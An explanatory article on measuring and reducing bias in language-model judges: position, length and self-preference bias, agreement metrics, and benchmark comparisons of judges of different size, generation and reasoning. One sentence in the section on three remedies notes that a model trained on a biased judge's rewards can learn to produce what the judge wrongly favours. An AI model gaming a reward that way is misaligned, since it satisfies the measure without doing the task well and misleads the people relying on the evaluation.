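# Reducing bias in AI judges: a stronger model, a debiasing prompt or a statistical correction

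## What a biased judge is, and three ways to correct one

A language model works as a judge when it grades or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use such judges to rank chatbots, choose the best of several draft answers and supply reward signals in training, mostly because human graders cost more and take longer. Some of a judge's errors are ordinary mistakes, but others come from bias, which means that its verdicts shift systematically with features unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers, their length or the name of the model that wrote them.

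In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that the order of two answers can change which one a judge prefers. They had a judge compare answers from two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, to 80 questions, showing it each pair once in each order. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer instead, with Vicuna-13B winning 51.3% when its answers came first and 23.8% when they came second.

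Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but two details are still relevant. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect their judgment, and this did not help enough. The effect also depended on how close the answers were in quality. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna-13B with the much weaker Alpaca-13B, it gave Vicuna-13B 92.5% of the wins in either order, and its verdict changed with the order on only 4 of 80 pairs. In the closer match between Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, its verdict changed on 37 of 80.

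### How a model judge works

In a pairwise comparison the judge sees a question and two answers, and names the better one, or a tie where the prompt allows that. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set the pattern that most later work follows. A condensed version of such a prompt, with one of their questions, looks like this:

> Compare the two answers for helpfulness, accuracy and detail. Ignore their order and length. Explain briefly, then finish with "A", "B" or "tie".
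>
> Question: Benjamin buys 5 novels at $20 each, 3 history books at $30 each and 2 philosophy books at $45 each. What is the total?
>
> Answer A: $115. Answer B: $295.

GPT-4 chose B. In its explanation, it correctly calculated the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but then added them up to $295. The correct total is $280, so both answers were wrong. GPT-4 gave $280 when Zheng and colleagues asked it only the question. A program that collects verdicts normally reads only the final letter, so it would have recorded a win for B.

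Alternatively, the judge can score one answer at a time, typically from 1 to 10. This requires fewer judgments when there are many models to rank, since six models need six scores per question but fifteen pairwise comparisons. However, single scores can miss small differences in quality. Two answers of slightly different quality may both get an 8. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to drift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Scoring answers separately removes bias from the order of the answers, but length, formatting and other sources of bias can still affect the score.

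### Bias, random error and lack of competence

A judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict if asked about the same pair a hundred times. It is perfectly reliable by the usual test, which is whether a measurement repeats. But if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, the judge is right half of the time, and a majority vote over the hundred repeats doesn't improve its accuracy.

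Taking the majority of repeated verdicts can reduce random error, but not bias. If a judge with no fixed leaning gets a certain pair wrong in 30% of its verdicts, the majority of three independent verdicts is wrong only 21.6% of the time, and the error rate approaches zero as more verdicts are added. But if the judge gets a pair wrong 70% of the time, taking the majority of three raises the error rate to 78.4%, because voting favours whichever verdict the judge already gives more often.

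Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, turn this into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the judge ranks the wrong answer of a pair above the right one. Then

p = p² + p(1 − p)

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. At p = 0.3 the split is 0.09 and 0.21. For the judge that always picks the first answer, p is either 0 or 1, the variance is zero and every error is bias. Buvanesh and colleagues had two open models rank their own solutions to maths, coding and puzzle problems, with more and more repeated scoring. Variance generally kept falling. Bias fell at first and then levelled off, and by extrapolation they estimate that it would make up 91% to 99% of the error at high budgets. *CyclicJudge (2026)* derives a similar result for average scores: more test questions and more generated answers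 shrink the random part of the error, while the part that comes from the choice of judge shrinks only when more judges take part.

In this accounting, "bias" covers every mistake that a judge makes repeatedly, whatever the reason, and one common reason is that the judge does not know the answer. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that the formula leaves out, between bias and errors of competence. A judge is biased when its verdict changes with an irrelevant attribute while the quality of the answers stays fixed. It makes an error of competence when it misjudges the quality itself. In one of the paper's examples, an answer gives the square root of 36 as 7, on the grounds that 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that accepts this answer makes an error of competence, because it gets the arithmetic wrong.

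It is less clear how far a model's ability to judge answers follows from its ability to solve problems. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a model that struggles to answer a question will also struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is plausible, and it favours stronger judges. But the bookshop verdict shows that a model can solve a problem and still misjudge answers to it, because GPT-4 could solve that problem but graded it wrongly when shown two wrong totals.

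Lack of competence can also look like bias in the data. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may favour its own work, or the question may be too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by replacing the judge's own losing answer with another model's losing answer and measuring how often the judge votes for the replacement. The paper applies this test to reproductions of four earlier studies of self-preference. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the studies' methods also appeared with the other model's answer, and only about half of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant. Some self-preference remained, but most of the apparent effect came from the judge's uncertainty on questions it could not handle.

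The right remedy depends on the type of error. Collecting more verdicts reduces random error but not bias. If a judge makes mistakes because it can't add, a more capable model may help, but an instruction to be fair won't. Correcting a bias requires removing the feature that triggers it, balancing that feature across the answers, or measuring its effect and subtracting it.

### The main biases

Researchers have named dozens of biases, and Zhou and colleagues test for twelve. Six recur throughout the literature:

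- Position bias favours an answer because of its place in the prompt.
- Length bias, also called verbosity bias, favours the longer answer even when it is no better.
- Formatting bias favours headings, bold type and neat layout over plainer text with the same or better content.
- Authority bias favours an answer that cites a source or an expert, including an invented one.
- Majority-cue bias, or the bandwagon effect, favours an answer that the prompt describes as popular, for instance with a line stating that 90% of people prefer it.
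- Self-preference favours the judge's own outputs over others of equal quality.

Most of these definitions require equal quality, which is hard to establish. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles and found that the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. That alone does not establish a length bias, since a longer summary may well contain more information. When they forced all summaries to a fixed share of the article's length, the longer one still won 57%, though it was only about one word longer.

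Position bias is the exception because researchers can detect it without human labels, which is probably why they have measured it most. Swapping two answers cannot change which of them is better, so, as Zarei and colleagues point out, a judge whose verdict changes with the order must be wrong at least once. However, a judge that picks the same answer in both orders can still be wrong both times.

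### Four measures, worked through on ten pairs

Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the human or reference label. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the human would agree if each kept their overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes when the order is swapped. Position bias is |P(first slot wins) − 0.5|, the distance between the first slot's win rate and one half, measured over both orders.

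Suppose models X and Y each answer ten questions, and the judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, with no ties allowed.

| Number of pairs | Human label | Judge's winner, X first | Judge's winner, Y first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | X | X | X |
| 1 | X | X | Y |
| 2 | Y | X | Y |
| 2 | Y | Y | Y |

With X first, the judge matches the human on 8 of 10 pairs, so agreement is 0.80. The human picks X on 6 pairs and the judge picks X on 8, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.55. Swapping the order changes the winner on 3 pairs, so the flip rate is 0.30. The first slot wins 8 times in one order and 5 times in the other, which is 13 of 20, or 0.65. The position bias is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15.

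The judge that always picks the first answer reaches an agreement of 0.60 on the same ten pairs when X comes first, but only because X is better in six of them. Its kappa is 0, its flip rate is 1 and its position bias is 0.5, the largest possible value.

Flip rate and position bias are easy to confuse. In a forced choice, position bias is at most half the flip rate. It equals half when every flip favours the same slot, and it is zero when the flips split evenly, as they would if the judge were guessing on close pairs. A high flip rate with almost no position bias therefore points to random error. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) distinguishes the two as position consistency and preference fairness.

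A win share is also unreliable when it comes from too few pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini judged and on 17 of 29 when GPT-4.1-mini did. Those counts correspond to position biases of 0.22 and 0.09, and chance could easily produce the smaller one.

The judge that always picks the first answer has milder relatives in use. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, repeated itself almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. It also had the largest position bias of the group, at 0.192. A team that checked only whether the verdicts repeat would have rated it the best judge available. (Its reported flip rate on the same questions is 0.189, which would break the limit of one half given above. The figures come from separate runs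 with ties allowed, so the limit does not apply to them.)

Ties also affect agreement figures, which are comparable only if they handle ties the same way. Norman and colleagues report agreement of around 0.85 on one widely used test set but a kappa near 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance explains only part of it, because with three possible labels and a chance level of one third, an agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that humans called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. Older results from the same test set fit this reading. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes without ties and 66% with them, and 66% agreement with the same chance level gives a kappa of 0.49.

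### The test sets

Four collections of answer pairs supply most of the evidence on judges, and they do not measure the same thing.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-part questions and about 3,000 votes in which expert-level human raters picked the answer they preferred or declared a tie.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in a more polished or engaging style. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the labels, compared with the 63% that Zeng and colleagues cite for MT-Bench, so a judge's errors on LLMBar are hard to attribute to differences in taste.

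JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer. Tan and colleagues collected 350 pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, each with one right answer and one that is subtly wrong. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, which keeps differences in style small. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a mistake, so a judge that always picks the first answer would score zero.

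RewardBench, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), has nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. It was built for reward models, which are trained to give an answer a single score, but researchers now use it for prompted judges as well. Its hard chat section includes all 419 pairs of LLMBar, so results on the two benchmarks are not independent. Norman and colleagues note that a standard way of loading the data puts every chosen answer in the first slot, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. They shuffled the slots before testing. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that scores are about 20 points lower on average on a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*.

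### Three remedies and an argument for the simplest

Someone with a biased judge can replace it with a stronger model, one that is larger, newer or has more time to think. They can also keep the model and change how they use it. A debiasing prompt might tell the judge to ignore length or to reason before it decides, and a procedure might have it judge each pair in both orders. Or they can leave the judge unchanged and correct its verdicts statistically, for example by estimating how much length changes the scores and subtracting that amount, or by checking the judge against a small set of trusted human labels.

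The stronger model is the least work: change one line of code and pay the higher bill. The case for it runs as follows.

1. Stronger models judge better.
2. Better judges are less biased.
3. The bias that remains is harmless.
4. So the sensible remedy is to buy the stronger model.

The first premise is most plausible when the judge's bias comes from a lack of competence. A "stronger" model could also mean a larger model, a newer one or one with more thinking time, and evidence for one of these may not apply to the others.

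The second correction is to use a stronger model. Wang and colleagues observed as early as 2023 that the order of the answers affected stronger models less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate across eight judges on LLMBar, though this result covers only one bias and one test set. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched for biases automatically and found fewer in the larger models of one family. But when the same team used its search to build a harder version of JudgeBench, four of five powerful judges did no better than chance.

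The third premise gets the least attention, and whether it holds depends on how the verdicts are used. Position bias largely cancels out in a win rate computed over thousands of pairs shown in random order, though it still distorts individual verdicts. Length bias does not cancel out when one of the two models usually writes longer answers. If the verdicts are used as a reward in training, the new model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly favours, and even a small bias may lead it to do so habitually.

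## Which errors shrink when the judge is stronger

Upgrading to a stronger judge often changes the model's size, generation and thinking time all at once. Many studies also change them together, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. Stronger judges clearly do better at picking the right answer when there is one. The evidence that they are less biased is more mixed, partly because researchers measure bias in ways that can give opposite results for the same model.

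### Twenty-one judges on three test sets

Norman and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges by nine providers, on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They compared the verdicts with the reference labels on all three sets and measured position bias on MT-Bench. They also had 17 of the judges repeat MT-Bench and JudgeBench in both orders, which gives flip rates. These are the results for eleven of the judges:

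| Judge | Released | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 0.484 | 0.782 | 0.015 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 0.435 | 0.653 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
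| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.440 | 0.633 | 0.008 | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 0.447 | 0.603 | 0.002 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Apr 2025 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.053 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Apr 2025 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

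On JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong, stronger judges perform much better. Kappa ranges from 0.271 to 0.875 across the 21 judges. Among Anthropic's recent models, it rises from 0.653 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.782 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.875 for Opus 4.6, while the flip rate falls from 16.4% to 8.5% and then 2.2%.

MT-Bench separates the judges far less than JudgeBench does, with kappas between 0.376 and 0.511, and it ranks them differently. Llama 3.3 70B comes fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from seventeenth to fifth. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, and knowing more helps a judge less in predicting preferences than in finding mistakes. A team that uses its judge to rate tone or helpfulness should therefore not expect the gains that JudgeBench shows.

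The MT-Bench kappas are also low because they seem to include the pairs that humans called ties, which the agreement figures leave out. Given the judges' average agreement, correcting for chance should lower it by about 0.09 on both MT-Bench and RewardBench. Norman and colleagues report average gaps between agreement and kappa of 0.10 on RewardBench, which has no ties, but 0.39 on MT-Bench. If 23% of the labels were ties, a judge that matched humans on 85% of the other pairs and on none of the ties would have a kappa of about 0.48. The MT-Bench kappa therefore partly measures whether a judge calls a tie when people do. The judges are also close together on the pairs where humans picked a winner, with agreement between 0.788 and 0.851.

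### Larger models

Comparing Haiku with Opus mixes the effects of size and age, since Haiku 4.5 came out about four months earlier. OpenAI's models allow a cleaner comparison because the full and mini versions of each generation come out close together. On JudgeBench, the two versions scored about the same in two of three generations. GPT-4o has a kappa of 0.309 and GPT-4o-mini 0.325, while GPT-4.1 has 0.487 and its mini version 0.466. Only the newest pair has a large gap, with 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.372 for GPT-5.4-mini.

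*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* covers models of known size, from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46% with 1.7 billion parameters to 62% with 4 billion and 68% with 32 billion. The smallest model did worse than chance, probably because the worse answers in LLMBar often look more polished. Between the smallest and largest models, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, but fell from 78% to 77% on PandaLM, another set of pairwise comparisons. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant steps were from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena.

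Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, compared two sizes of judge on images. For each of 300 prompts, the judge picked the best of three or four generated images three times, with the images in a different order each time. Seo checked the choices against human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the first image (27.8% expected by chance) | 48.8% | 27.3% |
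| Choice changes with the order | 59.7% | 43.0% |
| Rating gained over a random pick | 0.039 | 0.097 |

The larger judge had no preference for the first slot, but the order still changed its choice on 43% of prompts. That figure is not comparable with flip rates on pairs, because there are more images and more orders. A judge that picked at random would change its choice on about 92% of prompts. On the prompts where the order made a difference, the larger judge's picks still beat random ones by 0.068, while the smaller judge's fell 0.030 below random. Seo ran the larger model in a compressed form, but compressing the smaller one the same way barely changed its results, so compression does not explain the improvement.

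Average position bias follows model size less closely in Norman and colleagues' results. Gemini 2.5 Pro has almost none, at 0.002, while the smaller and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash has 0.125. But GPT-5.4 has more bias than its mini version, at 0.083 compared with 0.013. Even so, GPT-5.4-mini flips its verdict slightly more often than GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench and almost twice as often on JudgeBench.

### Newer models

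Newer generations of models score much higher on JudgeBench. Kappa rose from 0.633 for Sonnet 4 to 0.782 for Sonnet 4.6, from 0.603 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.841 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.606 for GPT-5.4.

Average position bias rose in all three cases, from 0.008 to 0.015, from 0.002 to 0.038 and from 0.045 to 0.083. It stayed small in the first two, and the third increase may be partly due to how the measure handles ties. But flip rates on JudgeBench fell, from 14.6% to 8.5% between the two Sonnets and from 18.1% to 10.5% between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict more often than GPT-4.1 did.

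Smaller updates may not improve a judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also follows four successive releases by the Chinese company MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, and finds no reliable improvement between neighbouring versions on any of its test sets. In pairwise comparisons, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next. All four had much lower flip rates on LLMBar (11.7% to 14.7%) than the smallest Qwen3 model (32.0%), but the newest release's rate was the highest of the four.

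The same tests suggest that length bias shrinks as judges improve. Adding harmless filler text to an answer produced a bias of 0.547 in the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 in the MiniMax models. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (at most 0.010) in any of their 21 judges. However, they used a single prompt and caution against concluding that length bias is solved.

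### More time to think

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Norman and colleagues switched this off or limited it to keep the judges comparable and to stop them running out of space before giving a verdict. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what the reasoning adds.

This also affects two of their findings. They had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, all built to think, would have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and it was the only one of the three they allowed to think, with an allowance of 128 tokens (word fragments). They still took the result as a sign that a thinking model does not reliably remove the bias. The second finding is the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may reflect thinking as well as size, because Pro had the same allowance and Flash had none.

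*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* offers a more direct comparison.

This 2025 paper tests one small judge, Qwen3 4B, with thinking on and off, on RewardBench questions to which the researchers added misleading features. When they padded the wrong answer, the judge's consistency rose from 73.9% without thinking to 83.5% with it. For the other biases, including position and majority cues, consistency rose from 83–91% to 91–94%.

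Larger judges may gain less from thinking. *Multi-Crit* (2025) compares judges of images and text with and without thinking. With thinking, models with 8 billion parameters improved on every measure, but larger ones improved little, and the researchers suspect that extra thinking may amplify the larger models' biases. Thinking also helped more with reasoning problems that have a checkable answer than with open-ended tasks. Increasing a judge's size had similar results, with the clearest gain among the smallest models and on questions with a right answer.

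### Position bias in multiple-choice questions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested size and thinking together, on models from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. They used MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 exam questions with four options each. They placed the correct option at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. The table gives this gap in percentage points for English questions, with built-in thinking off:

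| Model | Answers directly | Reasons step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that position bias is generally more severe in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Within the Qwen3 family, that holds when the models reason step by step, but when they answer directly, the 235-billion-parameter model has a larger gap than the 8-billion-parameter one. The gap also depends on language, and GPT-5.2 had one of 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning. The 32 billion figure is therefore only a rough summary of these results, and a team can't rely on it as a threshold for choosing a judge.

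Built-in thinking had a clearer effect. With it switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost equally accurate wherever the correct option appeared. DeepSeek-V4 had little room to improve, and its accuracy fell slightly.

An exam question only partly resembles a judging task. The model can work out the answer and then look for it among four short options, whereas a judge has to read two long answers, and often neither is simply correct. The results probably apply best to sets like JudgeBench, where solving the problem also determines the verdict. Comparing accuracy across positions can also miss some effects of position, because a model could get different questions right in each position and still have the same accuracy in all four.

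### Why studies disagree about position bias

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports that position bias is now negligible in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Norman and colleagues found a bias of 0.125 and a flip rate of 12.2% for the same model on MT-Bench. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of equal length and found flip rates from 24% to 53%.

The tie option is part of the explanation. Soumik measured position bias on 50 pairs of identical answers and let the judges call a tie. A judge that detects that the answers are identical will call a tie and show no bias. But Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that their judges already returned a tie every time the answers were identical. When the answers were only similar, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs and Claude-v1 on 24%. Passing Soumik's test is therefore not evidence that judges have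 improved.

Soumik's other results suggest that the order of the answers still matters, and the paper distinguishes position bias from sensitivity to position. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts. GPT-4o's accuracy then fell from 73% to 62%, so at least roughly 11% of pairs had a correct verdict in one order and a different verdict in the other.

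Removing the tie option creates a different problem, because forced choices do not show how many pairs the judge found too close to call. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that the share of ties cannot be recovered from such data. Suppose answer A wins 60% of forced choices. The judge might prefer A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, with no ties. Or it might have a real preference in only 20% of cases (12% for A and 8% for B) and split the other 80%, which are ties, 60 to 40 as well.

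Ties can also distort Norman and colleagues' measure of position bias. If ties count towards the total, a judge that calls a tie on 17% of pairs and divides its other verdicts evenly between the two slots gives the first slot a win rate of 0.415 instead of 0.5. Its position bias would be measured as 0.085, although it favours neither slot. Ties could account for most of GPT-5.4's 0.083, so the comparison with GPT-5.4-mini is weak evidence that the larger model is more biased.

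Studies also differ in how close the answers are. Position has little influence when one answer is obviously better, so a test on unequal answers can make a biased judge look fair. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), for example, rules out position bias only for a pair of models of clearly different quality. The summaries in the study by Zarei and colleagues, by contrast, were close to paraphrases of each other. In that study, the pairs on which a judge changed its verdict were barely more similar than the rest, so textual similarity is a poor guide to which verdicts will flip.

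How close two answers seem also depends on the judge. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A likely reason is that a judge can easily tell a right answer from a subtly wrong one if it can solve the problem. Otherwise both answers seem plausible, and their order may determine the verdict. If so, a stronger judge removes position bias mainly on problems it can solve, and much less where the choice is a matter of taste.

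Finally, an average can hide flips in opposite directions. Zarei and colleagues counted how often a judge picked the first slot in both orders and how often it picked the second slot in both. The two shares add up to the flip rate, and half the difference between them is the position bias. They also tried two prompt layouts, with the article either before or after the summaries:

| Judge and layout | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Flip rate | Position bias |
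|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 0.005 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.3% | 0.256 |

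In the first row, GPT-OSS-120b favoured the first slot on 136 of 1,200 pairs and the second on 148. These nearly cancel, so the position bias is 0.005, even though the order changed the winner on almost a quarter of the pairs. Similarly, Seo's larger image judge has no overall preference for the first slot, but many of its choices depend on the order.

The table also shows that the direction of the bias can depend on the prompt. Three of the four judges favoured the slot next to the article, which was the second slot when the summaries came first and the first slot when the article came first. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot in both layouts. A position-bias figure measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for the same judge with another prompt. A larger judge was not necessarily more consistent, since DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, had a higher flip rate than GPT-OSS-120b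 in both layouts.

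## Biases that a stronger judge keeps

Position bias tends to shrink on questions that a judge can solve, but greater ability may not remove the causes of other biases. A stronger judge may still favour its own answers, accept mistakes it would make itself, favour a model trained on its outputs, or respond to surface cues such as formatting. Some of these biases could get worse as judges improve, because strong models tend to make similar mistakes and developers often use the strongest ones to produce training data.

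### Self-preference on questions with a right answer

A strong model may vote for its own answers because they are right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using problems in maths, general knowledge and coding with checkable answers. Eleven open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The models that solved more problems voted for themselves more often, but they also judged more accurately. In maths comparisons where only one answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the times it picked its own.

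The judge did much worse when its own answer was the wrong one, still voting for itself on 86% of such pairs in maths and 73% in general knowledge. Larger models generally voted for their own wrong answers more often than smaller ones. A stronger judge may still make fewer of these mistakes in total, because its own answers are wrong less often. For example, if a weak judge's answer is wrong in 40% of pairs and it votes for itself in 60% of those, it makes this mistake on 24% of all pairs. A strong judge whose answer is wrong in 10% of pairs makes it on 8.6%, even if it votes for itself in 86% of those.

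The replacement test by Roytburg and colleagues subtracts the votes that another model's wrong answer would also get. These are their results for the Qwen2.5 family on general-knowledge questions:

| Parameters | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Left after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
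| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The remainder grows with model size, but the estimates for the larger models are less certain because they make fewer mistakes to test (50 questions for the largest model and 173 for the smallest). The pattern also varies between tasks. Llama 3.3 70B has a remainder of 23.3 points in general knowledge and −3.8 in maths.

The two studies got different results on whether reasoning before voting helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first, and that models trained to reason at length did so least often. Roytburg and colleagues asked ordinary models to reason step by step and got inconsistent results, with more self-preference in the Qwen models. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Reasoning can help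 a judge spot a mistake whoever made it. That lowers the number of votes for its own wrong answers, but doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between that number and its votes for another model's wrong answers.

Self-preference can also depend on what information the judge has about who wrote the text. *Self- and Other-Labels* studies recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's can shift the verdict in either direction.

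### Self-preference between equally good answers

In much of a judge's work, neither answer is simply wrong. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference in such cases in four steps:

1. Twenty models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points.
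3. Each of the twenty models compared its own answers with equally good ones from the others, in both orders. A vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times.
4. Each model also compared pairs of equally good answers by other models, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. The share of pairs in which it chose the target both times served as a baseline.

The self-preference score is the share from step 3 minus the baseline. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4% (the baseline), so its score is 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, so its score is −0.229.

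To measure ability, Yang and colleagues gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Model | Chose the clearly better answer | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 0.307 |
| Qwen3 235B | 86% | 0.090 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 85% | 0.035 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | −0.229 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | −0.151 |
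| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 82% | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 0.181 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% | −0.001 |

A judge's ability barely predicts whether it will favour itself. Thirteen of the twenty models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those thirteen, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured other models by more than 0.08, and three were close to neutral. The paper reports no clear linear correlation between answer quality and self-preference, but gives no coefficient. The correlation between judging ability and self-preference, calculated from the paper's figures, is about 0.17 across all twenty models and 0.15 among the thirteen.

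These figures barely support the further claim by Yang and colleagues that stronger models often have larger self-preference. The correlation rises to about 0.34 if the direction of the bias is ignored, but part of that comes from how the score works. Llama 3.2 3B almost never chose the same answer in both orders, so it could not have scored far from zero. The ability figures are also doubtful for some models. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking did little better than chance on the easy pairs, probably because the prompt required a single-letter answer and these models are built to reason first.

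### Can two other models define equal quality?

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which answers were equally good, and they have biases of their own. To check their decisions, Yang and colleagues chose 1,000 of the answers, with close scores to make the test hard, and had three experts group them by quality. The experts and the models agreed on whether two answers were equally good for 79.8% of pairs.

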